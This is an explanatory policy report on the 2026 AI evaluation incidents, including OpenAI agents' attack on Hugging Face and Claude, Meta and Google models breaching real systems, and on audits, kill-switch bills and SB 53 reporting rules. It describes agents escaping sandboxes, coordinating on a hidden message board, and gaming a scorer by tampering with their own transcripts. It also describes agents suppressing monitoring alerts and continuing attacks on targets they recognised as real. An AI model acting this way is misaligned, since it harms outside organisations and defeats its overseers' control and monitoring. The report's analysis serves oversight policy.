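# Independent audits and emergency shutdown rules after AI evaluation incidents

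## Evaluations, incidents and the two proposed remedies

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them before release, partly to learn whether a model could help someone carry out a serious attack. In 2026, models in some of these tests left their testing environments and attacked other organisations' computer systems by exploiting weaknesses in them. The Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), refers to "dozens of recent incidents" of this kind. An evaluation incident is any event in which a model under test acts outside the limits of the test, even if no one outside is harmed.

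Officials and lawmakers in California and Washington have responded with two main proposals. In an independent audit, an outside party examines whether a developer meets a stated standard and signs its finding. Under an emergency shutdown order, a government tells a company to restrict, suspend or switch off a model at once, before a full hearing. Politicians often present the two together, but they apply at different times and require different evidence.

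### What a frontier evaluation is

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. A frontier evaluation tests one of the most capable general-purpose models. The testers, who may work for the developer or for an outside group, pick an ability that worries them, such as breaking into a computer network. They write tasks with results they can check (such as whether the model obtained a file), run the model on each task, usually more than once, and score the runs. The developer then compares the scores with its safety framework, a published document that states which risks the developer tests for and what it will do at each level of risk.

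Evaluation scores affect what a company sells. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks that year.

Tests of hacking ability usually involve an agent, which is an AI model run in a loop with tools. The model proposes an action, such as running a command, then ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next action. This can continue for hundreds of steps without a person approving any of them. Testers give the agent practice targets inside a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate the agent from the internet and other systems.

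A transcript is the record of one agent run. It contains the agent's actions, the results from its tools and, where the developer keeps it, the model's chain of thought, which is the text a model generates on its way to an answer or an action. People who want to know why an agent did something tend to read the chain of thought first. It can be very informative, but it isn't guaranteed to match what produced the behaviour. It may also be getting less useful. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants audits for all frontier developers, said that it is becoming harder to understand why models do what they do.

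### Why testers switch safeguards off

A released model typically has several layers of protection. The developer trains it to refuse certain requests, adds filters that block dangerous questions or answers, and monitors accounts for misuse. Evaluators often remove some of these layers when they test a model's capabilities.

If a tester asks a model with safeguards to break into a mock bank and the model refuses, it scores zero, the same as a model that doesn't know how to break into a bank. The developer needs to tell these cases apart because users find wordings that get around refusals, and a thief who stole the model could train them away. Testers therefore measure how much damage the model could do with its safeguards off, so the developer knows how strong the safeguards have to be. They check whether the safeguards hold in a separate test, with the safeguards on.

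This method can make a test more dangerous than the product. The released model should refuse if a customer asks it to attack a bank. In the test, a model that no longer refuses some harmful requests may be given hacking tools and told to attack something, and it may be more capable than any model on sale. Only the sandbox and anyone monitoring the test then protect outsiders. If the sandbox fails, outsiders are exposed to a version of the model that the developer never meant them to encounter.

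OpenAI's description of the breach at Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, fits this pattern. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the breach "occurred during an internal evaluation which prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation", and that OpenAI had not released the model.

An incident like this is good evidence of what a model can do and of how well its developer contains its tests. It is much weaker evidence that the released product would do the same for a customer, or that the model would attack anyone without being prompted to. A test without incident doesn't show that the product is safe, either. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

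### Four activities that news reports confuse

Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* described its subject as "AI evaluators, who audit systems on behalf of the companies that create them". Its later article, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, called METR an auditing nonprofit, although METR stands for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. Auditing and evaluation are different jobs, but the confusion is understandable because one organisation can do both.

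| Activity | Who acts | When | On what evidence | With what result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating a model | The developer, or outside testers to whom it gives access | During development, before release, sometimes after | The model's behaviour on chosen tasks | A measurement of what the model can do or tends to do |
| Auditing a company | An outside party | At intervals, or before a release | Policies, internal records, test results and interviews, held against a stated standard | A signed finding on whether the developer meets the standard |
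| Investigating an incident | The developer, outside experts or a public body | After one particular event | Transcripts, system logs, accounts from staff and from those affected | An account of what happened, why, and what should change |
| Ordering a shutdown | A government official with legal power to do so | While the danger continues | Whatever is available at that moment | A binding instruction to restrict, suspend or switch off a model |

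Evaluation and audit are the easiest pair to confuse, but their results can conflict. A model might show alarming hacking ability in an evaluation while its developer passes an audit, because the developer found the ability, reported it and took every step its framework required. Another developer might have a harmless model but fail the audit because it skipped tests it had promised to run. Auditors look at evaluations among other things. In guidelines for policymakers that Jefferson Public Radio describes, Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology and his colleagues advise auditors to examine the incentives inside AI companies as well as the technology.

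California law partly separates assessing safety from assessing compliance. One 2026 statute, SB 813, creates a framework for independent verification organizations, outside bodies that assess AI systems for safety and risk. Another, AB 1405, creates a registry of auditors who assess compliance with state law. The state's November recommendations would partly merge the roles again. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, verification organizations would turn state standards into testing procedures, carry out continuing assessments and give regulators their unredacted findings. Someone drafting a law could reasonably want a single body to do all this, but "the auditor approved it" could then mean either that the model is safe enough or that the company followed the rules.

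An investigation starts from one event and works backwards to establish the facts, including any that no existing standard anticipated. It has no pass mark. There is less agreement on who should investigate than on who should carry out the other three activities. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus of more than two dozen House members plans to assess the causes of incidents when AI systems malfunction. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. A lawsuit can also bring facts to light, but the court decides whether the company is legally responsible, and that may leave out much of what engineers would need to know to prevent a repeat.

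"Kill switch", the popular name for a shutdown power, covers both an engineering duty for developers and a legal power for officials. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) describes a bill that would require developers to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. Under the same bill, the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A company could have the technical ability even if no official had the power to order a shutdown, but such an order would achieve little if the company could not stop its own system.

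Both remedies differ from a power to block a model's release, which Senate negotiators included in a September draft, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complains that the kill-switch debate has left unclear who would use the switch, what it would turn off and when its use would be justified. What it would turn off is especially hard to decide after an evaluation incident, because the system at fault may be a test system that the public never had access to.

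In June 2026 the federal government issued a related order, directing a halt to foreign use of two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) examines the episode. The order concerned who could use the models, and it did not come from any of the shutdown bills now before Congress.

### What each remedy is for

An audit checks a developer's claims before a failure or between failures. Audits are needed because the developer knows what tests it ran and how they went, while everyone else mostly has to take the developer's word. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, called its approach "trust but verify" and recommended clear ways for outsiders to check safety claims. An audit that finds a company's sandboxes fall short of its own rules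 may prevent a later incident, but audits are too slow to stop one already under way, such as an agent attacking a hospital.

A shutdown power limits harm while an incident is under way, and it is most useful when a developer cannot or will not act by itself. Jefferson Public Radio describes California's proposed power as one for cases in which companies refuse to contain a system. UA.News describes a broader trigger, which is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that people will lose control of the model. A developer that stops its agents promptly would never receive an order under the first description, but might under the second.

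Investigation gets less political attention than either remedy, but both depend on it. An auditor who doesn't know how earlier incidents happened may spend weeks checking controls that had nothing to do with them. An official deciding on a shutdown has to know whether the agents are still running, where, and whether the developer has really stopped them. The order has to come before a full investigation can finish, so officials would be acting on early facts, most of them from the developer. California's current deadline for reporting a critical safety incident to the state is 15 days, which is too long for emergency decisions. The November recommendations would cut it to 48 hours and have the state's Office of Emergency Services investigate after every shutdown order and revise its safety guidance accordingly.

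Bommasani and colleagues treated outside assessment and the reporting of harmful events as separate tools because, they argued, even perfectly designed safety policies will not prevent every serious harm. The same reasoning applies to shutdown powers, because a developer could pass every audit and still have an incident it fails to stop.

### Legal status in December 2026

By early December 2026, California had enacted reporting duties and rules about auditors, but most other measures were still proposed or voluntary. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, according to a California State Assembly analysis. It also created a channel for reporting critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, with civil penalties for noncompliance, according to the Governor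 of California (2025). SB 813 and AB 1405, also law, govern who may assess AI systems and how, but compulsory independent testing is still only a recommendation. Three proposals were pending in Congress: the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917); the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which would set national standards for audits and incident reporting, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026); and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538 and S. 5493), which remained in committee, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. California's November recommendations are not binding until the legislature acts, and the state does not currently have the shutdown power they describe. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Its signatories agreed to hire an external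 auditor by December 31, 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

Several of these positions could change within weeks. Lieu wants the AI Kill Switch Act passed before the current Congress ends in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not endorsed the changes, according to Lau and colleagues. California's legislators can introduce new bills from December 7, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has said he will move quickly to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law".

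## What happened in the 2026 testing incidents

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best documented of the year's evaluation incidents. OpenAI, whose agents carried it out, has published a detailed account, as have Hugging Face and a team from two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. In its technical report of August 26, OpenAI traces the problem back to May. Agents had been getting around restrictions on its research systems since then, and some staff had noticed.

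### Warning signs from May to early July

The first signs came during training. On May 8, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that required online files, but the agent had no internet access, which made the task impossible. OpenAI says this was unintentional. The agent kept looking for a way to get the files, and tried and failed to reach the internet through an internal service that supplied agents with software packages. On May 12, another agent that lacked a file left a note on the same service, asking whoever had the file to upload it. Other agents found notes like this one and wrote their own, creating what OpenAI calls a message board among agents it had meant to work in isolation.

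By May 26, agents had reached the internet through the package service. That day, agents found login tokens that Hugging Face users had left exposed online and used them to write files to Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI has found no evidence linking this activity to the July attack. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board, as well as instances of forbidden internet access.

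A month later, the company had another chance to step in. On June 26, agents gained administrator access to the package service while working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Each task requires an agent to exploit a particular software weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", as proof. On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious network activity. The responders traced it to the ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that stopping the run was not required.

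The agents stayed active until they overloaded the package service late on July 4. On July 5, responders found signs of an administrator-level compromise, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They then rebuilt it with tighter restrictions, and OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on July 7.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter summary of its findings, says that the leaders handling the July 5 response did not know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant. Other responders had identified the message board only eight days earlier, but the information did not reach those leaders. Staff fixed the weakness that the agents had used, but did not address how agents were working together to find weaknesses. Shortly after midnight UTC on July 8, agents reached the internet again.

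Most of this early history depends on OpenAI's own records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) deals almost entirely with events from July 7 onwards.

### The attack on Hugging Face

After the restart, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, according to METR. On the evening of July 8, an agent with an impossible task started a message board that agents later used in the attack on Hugging Face. More than 50 agents joined the board within a few hours, and about 1,200 eventually took part. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files by the end of July 13, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

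On July 9, agents broke into an application belonging to a customer of the cloud computing company Modal and later used it as a base. On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board. Early on July 11, agents began extracting confidential information from Hugging Face's servers, and that afternoon they ran their own commands there for the first time. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on a single server to having administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of machines that work as one system).

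By July 13, agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's live production servers. They had downloaded four private code repositories, read some private data and collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, internal network and messaging platform. Agents running an internal research model, which OpenAI never planned to release, did most of this. Other agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells, with reduced safeguards. They repeated one of the break-ins and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset.

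Hugging Face published its own technical timeline on July 27. Its investigators recovered about 17,600 actions, and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily counts: 3,779 on July 9, 1,135 on July 10, 7,677 on July 11, 3,892 on July 12 and 1,130 on July 13. Most of the actions failed (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face says the attack still succeeded because AI agents can test far more routes than earlier attackers could, and replace the failed ones faster. The timeline starts two days before the date OpenAI gives for the compromise of the production servers because it includes the agents' preparations on other systems.

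Nobody at OpenAI stopped the attack. METR found that activity fell sharply early on July 12, when many of the agents' runs ended at about the same time, for reasons METR could not determine. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13.

### How OpenAI learned of its own role

Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack by autonomous AI agents that had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform, and it could not tell which model powered the agents. It reported the attack to law enforcement. Its investigators first tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests.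 The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own machines.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. OpenAI's agents were still running. After July 13 they had turned to the company's internal systems, and at 12:03 UTC on July 19 a monitoring tool flagged unusual use of credentials for the package service. The actions that set off this alert had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI discovered the attack more or less by accident while investigating other activity by its agents.

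Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 UTC, about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool.

On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials replaced and learned that it had already replaced two of them after the breach. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies this as the point when OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package service in its own investigation.

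OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on July 21, ten days after agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. It said then that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This fairly describes the July 19 alert, but OpenAI needed Hugging Face's evidence to connect the alert to the incident at Hugging Face.

OpenAI took longer to shut down the model than to stop the test. On July 20, it blocked ExploitGym from running. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down all work using the family of research models involved, and on July 25 OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. On July 29, it shut down one more version that staff had since found. Shutting down that model faster would not have ended the whole problem, because a different unreleased model, from the same family as OpenAI's next flagship, Astra, had carried out part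 of the July 19 activity against OpenAI's own systems.

### What the agents were trying to do

In its first statement, OpenAI said the models broke in "to obtain test solutions directly from Hugging Face’s production database". Hugging Face similarly concluded that the agents were trying to steal the solutions rather than solve the challenge, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

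METR describes the motive differently. Within hours of starting the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any of their tasks without exploiting the software, so they had little reason to attack anyone just to get the answers. But they had read the public paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer, the program that grades their work, would also check whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way. They went into Hugging Face mainly to find records of other ExploitGym runs, which they hoped would reveal how the scorer worked. Some also tampered with their own transcripts in preparation for fooling the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

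METR's explanation is more convincing. It accounts for why agents kept going after they had the answers, and METR could read the agents' messages and chains of thought, while Hugging Face had to infer a motive from the attacker's actions. OpenAI's August summary falls between the two. It names the search for solutions online as a primary driver, but it also says that in many cases guesses about the grader kept agents attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the flag. Both could be true of different agents. The distinction matters for preventing a repeat, because hiding the solutions better would do little to deter agents that already have them.

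On either account, the agents were trying to pass a test, and many recognised that the attack went beyond the test. METR found that they joined anyway, partly because they expected the results to help other agents. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined. OpenAI quotes the reasoning of one agent that paused: "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm." Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline.

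### The causes OpenAI gives

OpenAI blames a combination of impossible tasks, models that persist for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew agents away from their assigned goals. The evidence that impossible tasks contributed is strong. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 (about 22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task may still be solvable, but METR also found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually been given an impossible task unintentionally. Agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to end up on the board, which fits OpenAI's claim about persistence.

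Training had also rewarded some of this behaviour. In one task, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the original, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI also reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main research model and found that agents had probed systems outside their tasks increasingly often as the run went on.

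According to OpenAI's own chronology, agents given impossible tasks in May had already looked for ways out of their sandboxes, left each other messages, reached the internet and used other people's Hugging Face credentials. The July attack was far larger and more damaging, but most of its elements had appeared in May. This makes it hard to accept OpenAI's description of the incident as an outlier that arose from "a rare and unexpected confluence of events".

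OpenAI also argues that its normal product safeguards would have made a difference. In preliminary tests after the incident, models were over 100 times less likely to attack outside infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software used in its products. It also says the chain-of-thought monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Both claims come from OpenAI's own work after the event. The monitoring claim also assumes that someone would have acted on the alert, but on June 27 staff investigated an alert and let the run continue.

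### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, covers 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of these runs, Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incident dated from April. In all three incidents, Claude was working with a test environment from Irregular, an outside company that helps Anthropic run security evaluations.

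Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The instructions also didn't limit where Claude could look for the flag. Claude therefore had some reason to treat whatever it found as part of the exercise, but the three models reacted differently when signs emerged that their targets were real.

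| Model | Runs | Reported harm | Reaction to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Took a company's credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data | Recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then used a security company's stolen credentials to get further into its systems | Considered that it might be on the real internet, then decided it was in a simulation |
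| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the main fault lay with the test setup rather than the models' aims. The false instructions support this view, as does Anthropic's finding that each model was still pursuing its assigned task. Opus 4.7's behaviour is harder to reconcile with it. In two of its four runs, the model reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise, but recognising a real target never led it to stop. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing its malicious software on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then made extensive efforts to publish it, and even tried to obtain money for a phone number so that it could register an account. The misconfiguration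 explains how Claude came into contact with real companies, but only partly explains why it kept attacking them.

The newest of the three models behaved best. Anthropic finds this encouraging but warns against concluding much from three isolated incidents that involved different tasks.

Anthropic began the review on July 23, stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, and had identified the three incidents by July 24. It notified Irregular and began contacting the affected organisations on July 27. The two it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

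Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a further review of recent internal evaluations of unreleased models, which found several misconfigured sandboxes that models had made use of. None of these cases compromised outside systems. In September, however, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in which a model had accessed a third party's systems without authorisation (Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*).

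### Cases at Meta, Google and the UK AI Security Institute

Much less is public about the remaining cases. In August, Meta confirmed a press report that one of its models had breached another company's systems during a security test. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* says the original report identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1. According to a Meta spokesperson, Irregular had misconfigured the test and accidentally given the model internet access. The model then exploited a weakness in a third-party service and changed the other company's internal systems. Meta has not named the company or explained what the model changed.

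Google has also acknowledged that one of its models accessed real systems without authorisation, and it too attributes this to a misconfigured test environment with a live internet connection.

Government testers have seen similar behaviour. In August, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI models had attacked "real people and organizations" during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models.

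OpenAI's list of incidents has grown too. On July 20, the day before it disclosed the Hugging Face attack, the company described a separate incident in which an unreleased model left its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing website. OpenAI had paused the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On July 28, OpenAI reported that agents in the Hugging Face incident had also used four accounts on four other services, and that agents in other evaluations had accessed a few more.

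By late September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its models might have affected them, according to Tom's Guide. Some agents had bypassed access controls or used exposed credentials. Others had used public wiki pages as message boards, and the pages later had to be cleaned up. A notice doesn't necessarily mean that an organisation suffered a serious breach, and OpenAI had said in July that it knew of nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face attack. Its review was continuing, and it expected to send more notices.

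### What the incidents have in common

In the best-documented cases, agents went off course after they got stuck. Many of OpenAI's agents had tasks that no model had ever solved. In two of Anthropic's three July cases, Claude had trouble reaching the fictional target and looked for another one. A broken task is a safety problem when a capable agent rarely gives up, even though a test designer might treat it as a routine fault that wastes a run. The agent needs an acceptable way to report that the task is broken and stop.

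The agents also had internet access that their developers did not intend, but they got it in different ways. OpenAI's agents had no direct connection and exploited weaknesses in OpenAI's systems to get one. Anthropic, Meta and Google say their models used a connection left open by mistake. Checking for a live connection before the test should have caught those mistakes, but OpenAI's setup could have passed that check and still failed once the agents started work.

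Irregular was involved in both the Anthropic and Meta cases, so examining only a developer's own systems could miss the source of a problem. Meta attributes the misconfiguration to Irregular, while Anthropic refers to a misunderstanding on both sides and says it is approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were its own.

In both cases with a published chronology, the developer detected the problem late. OpenAI's decisive alert came eight days after agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, and almost eight weeks after its staff first noticed forbidden internet access. Anthropic took about three months to find its earliest incident. Hugging Face detected the attack on its own systems, but the organisations that Anthropic reached were unaware of the break-ins, which might have remained unknown if Anthropic had not reviewed its transcripts. The number of incidents each developer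 reports therefore depends partly on how hard it has looked, and a company that reports none may not have searched.

The incidents differed most in how the agents worked together. Anthropic's six runs were separate, and Claude used basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords. At OpenAI, hundreds of agents divided up the work and shared discoveries, including previously unknown software weaknesses. When one agent's run ended, its discoveries stayed on the message board for the others to use.

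## Reporting an incident, and what authorities can compel

A developer that finds its model has broken into another organisation's systems must decide whether the law requires a report, usually before it knows much about what happened. In the United States, that depends on state law. According to Random Lengths News, no federal law required AI companies to report dangerous incidents when Governor Newsom issued his executive order on AI safety on September 18. California's SB 53 was already in force, but it requires reports of only a narrow set of events.

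### What counts as a critical safety incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places the duty on every frontier developer, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The total includes later training such as fine-tuning. The duty applies whether or not the developer has released the model. A critical safety incident is any of the following:

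- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves), or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

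A risk counts as catastrophic only if the model is likely enough to contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

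An agent might break into a company, read private data and copy the company's passwords without hurting anyone or causing a billion dollars in damage. The developer would then have to report the break-in only if the agent had also deceived the developer in the way the act describes. Deception is the only ground for a report that can apply before anyone has suffered harm.

It is also the only ground with an exception for evaluations, and the exception covers only behaviour the test was meant to produce. If a developer tests whether a model will disable its own monitoring, and the model does, the developer doesn't have to report it. But if the developer is testing hacking ability and the model deceives the people monitoring it, the most natural reading is that the exception does not apply, because the test was meant to elicit hacking. The act doesn't specify how closely the behaviour has to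 match the purpose of the test, so a company could argue that a test which encourages aggressive hacking also invites attacks on any control in the model's way.

The requirement of "materially increased catastrophic risk" is probably a bigger obstacle to reporting. The developer is the first to judge whether an incident meets it, and the act provides no baseline for measuring the increase. A developer could reasonably conclude that an agent had deceived its monitors to get a better test score, and that this didn't make a disaster on the scale of 50 deaths any more likely. Another developer could conclude from the same transcript that the model had learned to defeat oversight.

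The same question arises outside testing. According to the state's lawsuit, as described in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. The exception for evaluations would not cover agents doing ordinary work. Whether OpenAI had to report the episode would depend on whether the agents' conduct amounted to deception and how much it increased catastrophic risk.

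Lawmakers made the definition this narrow on purpose. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists amendments that addressed opponents' concerns. One limited certain categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm", and another cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The final wording fits poorly with the legislature's findings in the act, which state that reporting should help the government respond if dangerous capabilities emerge. To get warning of a new capability, a government needs to hear about incidents in which the capability appeared but nobody was injured.

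Newsom's September order asked experts to consider updating the definition to include "loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack", which suggests that his office doubted whether the current one did. The resulting recommendations, which the governor released on November 18, call for expanded incident reporting, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Legislators who take this up will have to define loss of control, a term SB 53 uses but doesn't define. The gap matters little now because the term has no effect unless someone is injured. If a loss of control became reportable even without an injury, companies and the state could disagree about whether an agent had been out of control when it exceeded its instructions for ten minutes and then stopped when told to.

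### What a report contains and when it is due

A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must within 24 hours tell an authority appropriate to the incident, such as a police force or a public safety agency.

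The 15 days run from discovery. The committee's analysis counts them from the incident itself, but the enacted text controls. Discovery can come months after an incident. Anthropic, for example, found its earliest break-in about three months after it happened. A developer that rarely examines its transcripts will discover fewer incidents and so have fewer deadlines to meet. The act also doesn't specify whether discovery means the first alert, when staff realise that their own model was responsible, or when they conclude that the event meets the legal definition.

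The report is short. The state's form must ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of the model. The developer doesn't have to state whether the agents are still running, name the organisations affected or supply transcripts. It may amend the report if it learns more, but it doesn't have to. SB 53 also doesn't require the developer to tell the victims. This is a serious omission, because the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed the break-ins.

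Only the company that trained the model has a duty to report. An organisation attacked by an agent has no such duty, and neither does a contractor that tests another company's model, unless the contractor is itself a frontier developer. Either can report through the channel that the Office of Emergency Services must provide for the public. The office has to review reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review reports from the public. That choice could matter, because in the incident Hugging Face disclosed in July, the victim knew about the attack for several days while the developer responsible did not.

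A large frontier developer, defined as one with annual revenues above $500 million, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for failing to report, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue to recover the penalty. A smaller company that trains a frontier model has the same duty to report but would not face this penalty.

The state may also learn about some near misses from summaries that large developers must send to the Office of Emergency Services. The summaries describe the developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, and are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. Developers' safety frameworks must also address the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. A summary could include an incident in a test, but the company decides what the assessment covers and how much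 detail to pass on.

Authorities can also learn about incidents from employees. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that their employer has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter. The 2025 amendments removed protection for contractors. California's expert panel now recommends protecting contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. This would matter for evaluations because outside contractors build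 or run some of the tests.

The act defines "critical safety incident" twice, and the differences could cause trouble. The definition for whistleblowers is broader than the one for developers' reports. It includes the theft of model weights that causes only property damage, and it covers a broader class of models. An employee could therefore have grounds to treat an event as a critical safety incident when the developer has no duty to report it as one. Anyone amending the definition will need to change it in both places.

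### Who can read the reports

The public cannot obtain these reports from the state because SB 53 exempts them from the California Public Records Act, along with summaries of internal risk and disclosures by employees. The California Legislature said that publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That concern is reasonable in the first days after an attack, when a report may describe a weakness that no one has fixed. The exemption has no end date, though, and the concern is less persuasive a year later.

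Despite the exemption, the attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services can share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering trade secrets and security. The act has no similar provision for sharing them with foreign governments or the organisations that were attacked. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026. If a developer reported such an event to California, Australia might still have to rely on the developer to inform it.

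From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual anonymised, aggregated report on the incidents it has reviewed. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, the office will find it hard to describe an incident in useful detail without revealing which developer was involved. Until the first report appears, outsiders have no official way to check whether a company reported an incident to the state. Most of what they know about the 2026 incidents comes from companies' voluntary disclosures, investigators, journalists and lawsuits.

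### Rules in New York and the European Union

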